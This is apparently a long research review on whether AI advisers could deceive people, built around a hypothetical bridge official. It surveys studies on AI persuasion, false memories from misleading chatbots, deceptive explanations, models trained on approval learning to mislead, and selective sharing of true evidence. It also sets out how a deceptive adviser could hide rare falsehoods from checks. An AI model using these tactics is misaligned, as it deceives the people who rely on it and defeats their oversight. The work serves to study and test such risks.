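After the adviser changes the official's mind about the contractor, the official still has to sign something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

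The AI systems that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signatures by 16.2 points. Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not.

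Someone persuaded by a petition can still close the page and do nothing. The official has to either renew the contract or let it lapse, so changing what she believes about the bridge is probably more likely to change what she does.

The fourth experiment in the expert study tested whether AI could raise money. Participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more. The stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type, so we can't tell how they would have done on a doorstep.

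In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points a median of 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading would not help the official if she signed the contract in the same week.

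### Model size, training and instructions

Early results suggested that AI persuasion would soon level off. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people political messages written by 24 language models. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both every time can't gain much from being larger.

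Models have more room to improve at persuasion in conversation than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The table shows what else affected persuasiveness.

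| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

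The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was slightly larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundred times more computation. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to.

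The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

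Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Under most instructions, 78% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, but only 62% were when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model that was told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

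An adviser that got 30% of its facts wrong would probably fail the official's first spot check. The deceptive bridge adviser is wrong only 1.2% of the time, so to copy the most persuasive systems in these experiments, it would have to be far more accurate than they were. That may be possible, because some models in the expert study were more accurate than the human persuaders. But a developer who rewarded an adviser only for persuading people might get one that the official would soon stop trusting.

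General ability is also a poor guide to persuasiveness in present models. Chen and colleagues note that when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 50.7% on an expert-level exam on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 24.9%. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of their experiments, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. The researchers conclude that recent gains in capability have made AI more persuasive, because the models they tested beat campaign advertisements and an older model had not. But the advertisements lasted at most a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so capability is only one possible reason for the difference.

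### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Suppose a superintelligent system used a million times as much computation in training as today's leading models. That is six tenfold increases, so at 1.59 points each, the gain would be about 9.5 points. A system that now moves people by 12 points would then move them by about 21. A shift of that size could decide many elections, but it would not make most people believe whatever the system wanted.

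The estimate goes far beyond the data, which covered models whose computation differed by a factor of somewhat more than 10,000. It also doesn't account for better training methods, which have sometimes mattered more than size. Still, the relationship is logarithmic, so each further gain of 1.59 points takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

The reader's time also limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. In the expert study, going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that rate held, an AI that made 148 claims would gain another 5.2 points. At the same number of words per claim, that would take about 7,600 words. A superintelligent system could write them instantly, but the official would still need about half an hour to read them.

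People who expect a ceiling can also point out that when the AI was held to the same length and speed as the coached debaters, it was no better at changing minds, even though it had read far more than any human. Differences in how persuasive humans were also tracked how many claims they made, which leaves less room for a subtle skill that a superintelligent system might perfect. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and the official knows a lot about her bridges. Hackenburg and colleagues add that some influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

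This is a strong case that a superintelligent system would not be vastly better at arguing about politics with a stranger for fifteen minutes, but we can infer much less from it about the bridge adviser. A draw with the world's best debaters shows that AI had matched the best humans at that length and speed, but not that this is the highest level possible. The AI persuaders in the expert study were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all four developers have since released newer models. None of these systems was superhuman at understanding people, so the experiments couldn't show how much such an ability would help.

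### Strangers and familiar advisers

The weak results for personalisation are the best evidence that knowing someone adds little to persuasion, but the models tested had little information about each person. In the *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, models could use a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation never added more than 1 point. An adviser that had handled the official's email for three years would know far more, including which colleagues she trusts, which mistakes she fears repeating and which reports she never opens. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tailored messages to the person, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting.

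Tailoring can even make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a decision much like the official's. A fictional city planned to build a flood barrier, and experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant was most persuasive when it was plain and impersonal. It was less persuasive when it explained things in terms of the person's job or hobbies, or when it added praise and emojis, but when it did both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

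Whatever the assistant's style, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. This is worrying for the official, because it suggests that an AI can overturn expert advice with a few arguments when people have no settled view. But every participant talked to an assistant, and the assistant always had the last word, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds if a person had made the same arguments or if the experts had replied. Nobody had to live with the consequences of the decision, and it had no right answer.

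These people had also never used the assistant before. The closest evidence on a familiar adviser is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, they came to rate the AI as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and said they were more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the AI remembered the earlier conversations. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or a subject-matter expert.

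Akbulut and colleagues studied five days of advice about relationships, which differs greatly from years of advice about public works. They also did not test whether people would accept a false claim from the AI more readily on the fifth day than on the first. Even so, their results suggest that contact alone may build trust, without any special insight into the person. An experiment with strangers can't measure this effect, so it could underestimate the adviser's influence even if the adviser argued no better than today's systems. It could also overestimate that influence because, as Simon notes, researchers pay participants for their attention.

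### Volume as a substitute for insight

How much a better understanding of the official would help depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Or a long list may be more likely to include an argument the listener finds convincing.

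Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being one that changes the official's mind, and the AI can't tell which. If it makes 12 claims, the chance of including at least one such claim is about 46%. If it makes 37, the chance is about 85%. A system that understood her well enough to pick the right claim could make only that one. If persuasion works this way, today's systems make many claims because they can't tell which will work, and a superintelligent system could do better than any of them with a single sentence, such as a false repair date that answers the official's one remaining doubt. If each claim adds only a little, or if people are impressed by the length of the list, understanding her better would help much less.

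Researchers could test whether more capable systems persuade better by fixing the number of claims and varying only how they are chosen. They might draw up 40 true claims in favour of a decision with real money at stake and show each participant five. Some participants would see five chosen at random. Others would see five chosen by a model from one of several generations, after it had read months of conversations that the participant had agreed to share. If the newer models' choices persuaded people much better than the older models' choices, then insight into a person grows with capability, and we could learn little from the ceiling in the present data. If even the newest models' choices persuaded no better than random ones, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

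The same experiment could test familiarity. Half of the participants would get the five claims from an assistant they had used every day for months, and half from one they had never used, with the same wording and the same information about them. Studies that follow people over time are practical, since *Talk2AI* (2026) recorded persuasive conversations between AI systems and 770 Italian adults in four waves. In a later stage, researchers could replace one of the five claims with a false one and count how many participants made the wrong decision.

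That stage would be the hardest to run. Participants would have to agree beforehand that their assistant might mislead them, which may make them more careful than an official without that warning. Asking for consent months in advance might reduce the problem, since participants would have time to get used to an assistant that had so far told them the truth.

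## Whether people notice false claims among true ones

A false repair date can settle the bridge decision only if the official doesn't notice it is false. She might notice because the adviser seems dishonest or because the claim conflicts with what she knows. Psychologists have tested both kinds of detection for decades, and researchers have recently run similar tests with AI systems. People usually do badly, although few of the experiments gave them much reason to try hard.

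### Telling lies from truths

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths on the spot, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo also looked for people with a talent for detecting lies. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the luckiest of that many people would get by guessing. People with experience judging lies did no better than others.

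Suppose the official judged each of her adviser's 5,000 claims as accurately as the average participant. She would suspect about 5 of the 10 placed falsehoods, but also about 1,950 of the other claims, so only one in 415 of her suspicions would be correct. Judging only the 40 claims about the bridge would hardly help. She would suspect 16 of them, and about 5 of those would be false, compared with 4 if she picked 16 at random.

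If she assumed every claim was honest, she would be right 99.8% of the time. This is roughly why people trust each other by default, according to communication scholar Timothy Levine's (2014) truth-default theory. Levine defines truth-bias as the tendency to believe other people are honest whether or not they are. The truth-default is more passive, in that people don't consider that they might be hearing a lie until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, a suspicious manner, a tip from someone else or a statement they already know to be false.

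The bridge adviser gives the official almost none of these prompts, and even a prompt may not be enough. Levine traces the theory to an experiment he ran with McCornack, who developed information manipulation theory. They made some participants highly suspicious, but even those participants leaned towards believing what they heard.

These results apply only partly to the official. Participants in such experiments mostly judged strangers by how they looked and sounded, and the adviser has no face or voice. The experiments also typically contained as many lies as truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Participants were also told to look for lies, so they had more reason to be suspicious than the official does. Reading the claims instead of watching the speaker may not help much, since people in the AI persuasion experiments could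 barely tell which partners were telling them falsehoods.

People do much better when they know why someone might lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who were given information about the speakers' incentives distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. The researchers had chosen an incentive that predicted lying, so motives in ordinary life would reveal less. The official would still learn more from asking what her adviser stands to gain than from studying its tone. She could find out whether a human adviser owned shares in the contractor's firm, but she may have no way to find out what an AI system's training has led it to pursue.

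### Errors that people had the knowledge to catch

The official's knowledge of bridges should protect her better than her sense of who is lying, but the illusory truth effect may weaken that protection. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. A familiar statement is easier to understand, and people seem to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

In 2015 the psychologist Lisa Fazio and her colleagues tested whether knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. Participants read a list of statements, some of them false, such as the claim that a sari, rather than a kilt, is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. They then rated old and new statements for truth, and a separate quiz tested which facts they knew. They rated the repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones even when they knew the right answer, which suggests that people don't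 always use what they know when they judge a statement.

The effect is a shift in average ratings, so many participants will still have thought the sari claim was probably false. It also depends on how people first read a claim. Nadia Brashier and her colleagues found in 2020 that repeating a statement no longer made it seem truer if people had judged its accuracy on first reading and knew the relevant fact. An official who considers whether a claim about a repair is true when she first reads it has some protection against later repetition, but only if she knows something about the repair.

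Experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues come closer to the scenario, because they planted errors in a longer text. Participants read short stories whose characters made true and false claims about the world. On a general knowledge test afterwards, they often gave the stories' wrong answers. In a 2013 version led by Fazio, participants took a similar test two weeks before reading the stories. Many who had correctly answered that Edison invented the light bulb later answered Franklin, because they had read it in a story. Those who had been most confident of the right answer also made such mistakes, and the stories misled people as often about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't.

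In 2006, Marsh and Fazio tested two ways to keep readers from repeating errors in stories. Warning them that the stories contained errors made no difference. Asking them to press a key whenever they spotted an error led them to repeat fewer errors later, but they still repeated some. Readers could catch some errors, but they didn't look for them unless they had to mark each one.

Fiction is an odd test of this because people rarely read stories to check facts. The official expects an inspection summary to be accurate, which could make her either more careful or more trusting. The errors in the stories also didn't affect readers' lives, whereas the official could lose her job over a wrong repair date.

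A true statement can also make people more likely to believe a false one next to it. Alessia Barchetti and her colleagues called this the half-truth effect in 2022. In two survey experiments, they joined unrelated claims with wording that suggested one caused the other. People believed a false conclusion more when a true premise came before it, but they believed the whole statement less when the false part came first.

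Suppose the adviser writes that the cracked joints are sound because the contractor hired a new chief engineer in May. The official can confirm the hiring with one phone call, and doing so may make her more confident about the joints, which she hasn't checked. But two surveys can't establish how strong this effect is, and an official whose job is to assess contractors may be quicker than a survey participant to see that hiring an engineer doesn't repair a joint.

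### False memories after a conversation with an AI

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, ran the closest test so far of an AI that mixes falsehoods into accurate information. They gave each of 180 people an article to read about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, participants went into one of five groups:

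- one group did nothing further;
- one read an honest AI summary of the article;
- one read a summary that mixed in false points;
- one discussed the article with an honest chatbot;
- one discussed it with a chatbot that mixed in false points.

Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether a particular point had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared and five were false.

Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest real ones. They were also less sure of the real points they remembered than people who had used an honest AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih describes that increase as small enough to be due to chance.

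*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers*, an undated blog post about the experiment, reports that false memories were 2.92 times as common after the misleading chat as among people who had only read the article. Even if the post reports it correctly, the figure needs caution because each group had only 36 people and each person had only five false points to misremember.

The questions were about what the article had said, not what was true. A participant who answered wrongly may have remembered the point but forgotten that it came from the chatbot. For the official, this mistake could be worse than an ordinary false belief. If she thinks she read about the March repair in the engineer's report, when she only heard about it from her adviser, she will count one source as two and see no need to open the report.

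In an earlier experiment, much the same team showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then asked most of them 25 yes-or-no questions about it (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*). Five of the questions assumed something false. One of these asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

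Some participants answered on an ordinary form, some answered a scripted chatbot, and others answered a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had told the language model to agree with whatever the participant said, so it praised people for confirming the camera and explained how useful the footage of the car would be. A control group skipped this stage. The table shows the share of the five false details that each group later remembered as real.

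| How the questions came | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| A form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| A scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| A chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form alone doubled the false memories, so misleading questions cause much of the effect even without AI. Both chatbots asked the same questions, but agreement and praise from one of them raised the share from 26.8% to 36.4%. This suggests that a sycophantic adviser could reinforce someone's false memory without intending to. A week later, the gap between the agreeable chatbot's group and the control group had shrunk from about 26 points to 16, because the control group had made more mistakes.

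Chan and colleagues also found that people who were more interested in crime investigations were more likely to form false memories. Interest in a subject does not seem to be enough to protect people from false memories, at least when the facts come from a video they can't replay.

Pictures may add to the effect. An overview by the MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or altered versions. AI-generated videos made from altered photographs led to about twice as many false memories as the unaltered photographs. An adviser with access to the inspection files could attach a picture of a repaired joint, and the official might later remember seeing the repair on site.

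This evidence doesn't show that an AI could make people remember whatever it liked. In a 1990s experiment, researchers told participants that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children, and a quarter came to report that they had. A recent replication put the share at 35%. But Tombs, in *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, describes a reanalysis of the replication's transcripts, which found that the people whom the researchers had judged to have false memories recalled, on average, fewer than two of the six main details. Some did not recall being lost at all. In the AI experiments, however, the false details were small additions to something that participants had really read or seen. Falsehoods placed in a mostly accurate account are also small additions, so the difficulty of creating an entire false memory does little to protect the official from them.

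People who avoided these errors did not necessarily notice the false claims. In the robbery experiment, participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot still rejected about 64% of the false details. Many may have remembered that there was no car without wondering why a police chatbot had mentioned one. The official needs not only to remember correctly but also to realise that her adviser has told her something false, so that she looks more closely at its other claims.

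### Explanations that make false claims convincing

People find a claim more convincing when it comes with a reason, and an adviser can usually give one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and the person could change the rating. For half the participants, the AI also gave an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

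When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. The effect was larger when the AI wrongly called a true headline false. Belief then fell by 1.72 points, and by a further 0.72 with an explanation.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may come from the 1-to-5 rating scale. If someone rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

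Some of the explanations were illogical, meaning that the headline could still be false even if everything in the explanation was true. These were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines. This is some evidence for the vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe, but such vigilance offers little protection against a superintelligent system, which would rarely make a mistake in logic. The false repair date supports the adviser's conclusion, so checking the reasoning would not reveal that the repair did not happen.

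People who scored higher on a test of whether they stop to question their first answer had no detectable advantage. Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, AI had a smaller lead over human persuaders among people who knew more about the issue. Self-described knowledge is a poor measure of real knowledge, however, so the headline finding may not apply to experts such as bridge engineers.

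*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people that varied the detail and confidence of an AI's answers. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers made people adjust how strongly they held a view, but were less likely to make them switch sides. An adviser that admits some doubt may therefore be more influential than one that never does, so overconfidence isn't a reliable warning sign of deception.

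Wu and colleagues also found that participants moved away from the AI's answer in a surprisingly large number of trials, often because they had misread which side it was on. If an AI adviser depended on ten false claims, some would fail this way because people were inattentive rather than suspicious.

Training can reward convincing explanations even if nobody wants to deceive anyone. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a language model on human approval made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. They accepted wrong answers from the trained model more often than from the original, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems. The result became a standard example of how training on approval could teach a model to mislead.

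That finding now looks less secure. In 2025, other researchers reviewed the paper's code and argued on LessWrong that bugs had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The Google DeepMind experiment on training with a critic gives better support for the general mechanism, although the judge there was a weaker AI model. It is still unclear whether the same happens with careful human judges and current models.

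### Suggestions that people take for their own ideas

The official also writes with the adviser's help. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and its suggestions favoured one side. Their writing moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many did not notice that the suggestions were slanted.

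Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other political issues. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not reliably prevent these shifts, whether the warning came before or after they wrote.

This differs from believing a false claim, because the topics were matters of opinion and the suggestions did not have to be false. But it suggests another way a false claim could escape notice. If the adviser completes the official's memo with "following the repairs in March" and she accepts the suggestion, the claim appears under her name. Her colleagues will take it as hers, and she will be the one defending it if someone asks.

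### Who stops to check

Some people check what an AI tells them even when they have no particular reason to be suspicious. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

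People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its answer was absurd. Liao and Sundar also tested ways to get people to verify the answer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to press it, while others had to press it before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who pressed the button trusted the assistant less and were less likely to accept the false claim. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

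The icon failed, as did Marsh and Fazio's warning about errors in stories and the warnings about biased writing assistants. People did better when they had to respond to particular claims, by pressing a key for each error or a button for each answer. A notice on the official's screen that AI can make mistakes would therefore probably do very little, but requiring her to open the source of any claim she puts in a contract file might do much more.

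The optional button probably overstates how much checking helps, because people who chose to press it may already have been more sceptical. The share who pressed it, half of the participants, was high only because they had one answer to check. The official gets 20 claims a day. If each check took five minutes, checking half of them would take her 50 minutes every day, mostly to confirm things that are true. She would soon start to save her checks for claims that look strange, such as the one about ginger, and leave an ordinary-looking repair date unchecked. The button would also be useless if the adviser supplied the evidence behind it.

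### Testing experts who have something to lose

Most of these experiments used topics that participants knew little about and had no reason to care about. Participants lost nothing if they misremembered an article about Thailand, for example. These conditions probably make people look more careless than they are at work, which is the main reason to doubt that the results would apply to an official who has to sign a contract.

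But other features of the experiments probably made people look more careful than the official would be. In the robbery experiment, one question in five was misleading, compared with one in 500 of the bridge adviser's claims that is deliberately false. Participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes, so they had no record of good advice to weigh against a doubtful claim. The false claims also came from researchers or fairly weak models, not from a system that had worked out what a particular reader would overlook. We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because no experiment has varied them together.

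In a decisive test, researchers would give professional contract assessors an AI assistant to use for several months. The assistant would be accurate except for a few deliberately placed falsehoods. The researchers could use old contracts whose outcomes are known, so that mistakes would do no real harm, and pay substantial bonuses for good decisions, so that participants had something at stake. Participants could telephone colleagues, open files and ask for inspections, as they would in their jobs.

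Each placed falsehood would have a true counterpart. Half of the participants would read that the contractor repaired the joint in March, and the other half would read that it did not, regardless of which version was false. The researchers would count how often people questioned, looked up or rejected each version. This would separate noticing a falsehood from general suspicion, because people who doubt everything would question the true version as often as the false one.

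If participants questioned 10% of the true versions and 20% of the false ones, about 200 readings of each version would reliably show the difference, assuming the readings were independent. If they questioned only 12% of the false ones, about 3,800 readings of each would be needed. At the bridge adviser's rate of one falsehood every 25 working days, 200 participants would meet only about 480 falsehoods in total over three months. The experiment could therefore show whether experts are good at noticing rare falsehoods, but measuring a slight ability would require many more participants.

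The researchers should also give some participants an assistant that tells one falsehood in every ten claims. If experts caught most falsehoods at that rate but few at one in 500, it would mean that people stop checking an assistant with a good record, and that short experiments full of errors have made people seem more alert than they would be in an office. If experts caught half of the falsehoods at both rates, the official would miss all ten falsehoods only about once in 1,000 times, and the adviser would almost always have to answer a question about at least one of them.

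## Whether misleading people requires falsehoods

An adviser that expected the official to catch half of its falsehoods might stop telling them. It could still mislead her by choosing which true claims she saw, and three of McCornack's four ways to mislead need no false statement. If this worked nearly as well as lying, checking whether each claim is true would protect her much less than it seems to.

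### How a prosecutor wins without lying

A biased sender can change the decisions of a perfectly rational person who knows about the bias, without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run.

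If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts 30 of every 100 defendants. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

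Half of the 60 defendants in the first row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence.

The adviser could do the same with the bridge. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the contractor's work is sound, and will renew the contract if that chance reaches 50%. The adviser could recommend a visual inspection that passes all sound work and three-sevenths of unsound work. The official would then renew 60% of the time, and every inspection result she read would be true.

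The prosecutor's influence is limited because the judge's beliefs have to average out to the 30% she started with. Out of 100 cases, she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to 30%. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get at most 20% of all defendants convicted. The judge is also not deceived, strictly speaking, because she knows when she convicts that there is an even chance she is making a mistake.

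This depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of later research, that the receiver sees which method the sender has chosen before she sees the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor could not gain more from any other form of communication with the same judge, even one that left him free to lie. If he could say anything he liked, a judge who knew his aims would expect him to call every defendant guilty and would ignore him.

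The bridge official does not know how her adviser picks its evidence. A prosecutor could exploit similar ignorance in a judge. If she wrongly believed that his investigations never made mistakes, he could choose one that always pointed to guilt and get 100 convictions out of 100, at least until she became suspicious that no defendant was ever found innocent. He would still be reporting each result truthfully. He needs her to be wrong about how the evidence is produced, but he doesn't have to say anything false about the defendant.

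### Sharing only the real studies that help

The American tobacco industry relied on this kind of mistake. In December 1953, after research linking cigarettes to cancer had alarmed the public, the heads of six major companies agreed to use science to dispute the link. The next year their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others.

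*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a computer simulation in which a propagandist tries to mislead policy makers without inventing or altering any studies. A group of scientists tests whether a new treatment works better than an old one, which succeeds half the time. The new treatment is better, but the policy makers start out sceptical of it. They hear from some of the scientists directly and also from the propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

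In many versions of the simulation, the scientists become almost certain of the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the falsehood. Small studies make this possible. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will show it failing more often than it succeeds. With 20 scientists each running one such study, the propagandist can expect about five useful results in every round. The share of misleading studies falls to 13% with 100 patients per study, and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

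The policy makers do better when studies are larger, when the new treatment is much better than the old one, and when they listen directly to more of the scientists. They often do worse when there are more scientists they don't listen to, because the propagandist then has more results to choose from that are misleading by chance.

The policy makers in this model are less careful than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. They update correctly on each study but never account for the propagandist having selected it. They may also count a study twice if both the scientist and the propagandist share it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

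Weatherall and colleagues describe outright fraud as riskier than selectively sharing real results, and often less effective. Fraud is clearly riskier, but their simulations did not include a propagandist who fabricates results, so they did not test which is more effective. Their findings suggest that fabrication would help most when studies are so large that almost none of them point the wrong way. A propagandist who shares only real results would then have almost nothing to share, but one willing to commit fraud could still invent some.

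Selection can also mislead by changing the subject. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist whose sound research tied lung cancer to asbestos, which gave the industry something other than cigarettes to talk about. The bridge adviser could likewise answer every question about the contractor's welding with an accurate report on road salt.

Giving both sides equal coverage can also mislead people. In another version of the simulation, policy makers heard only from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They reached the truth more slowly than when the journalist picked results at random, and reporting this way never improved their beliefs. If nine of the bridge's inspections had bad results and one had good results, an adviser that summarised one of each would look even-handed but badly mislead the official.

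### Conspiracy theories argued with true claims

These models show what selection can do to simulated policy makers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on people, in four studies with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Participants then discussed the theory with an AI that researchers had told to argue for or against it, and rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

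The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the researchers gave the model permission to invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

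When the model was free to lie, it was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. But in the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory 97% of the time.

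Telling the model to use only true claims cut its effect by nearly two-thirds, but much of that drop came from conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory as instructed. This happened in about 15% of the conversations with that instruction. In these, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's, or between 7 and 8 points. On that comparison, the freedom to lie accounted for only about a third of the standard version's effect.

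That fraction is rough because the researchers recruited each study's participants separately, and those in the third study were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers also had not registered a separate plan for the third study in advance. The model still made some false claims.

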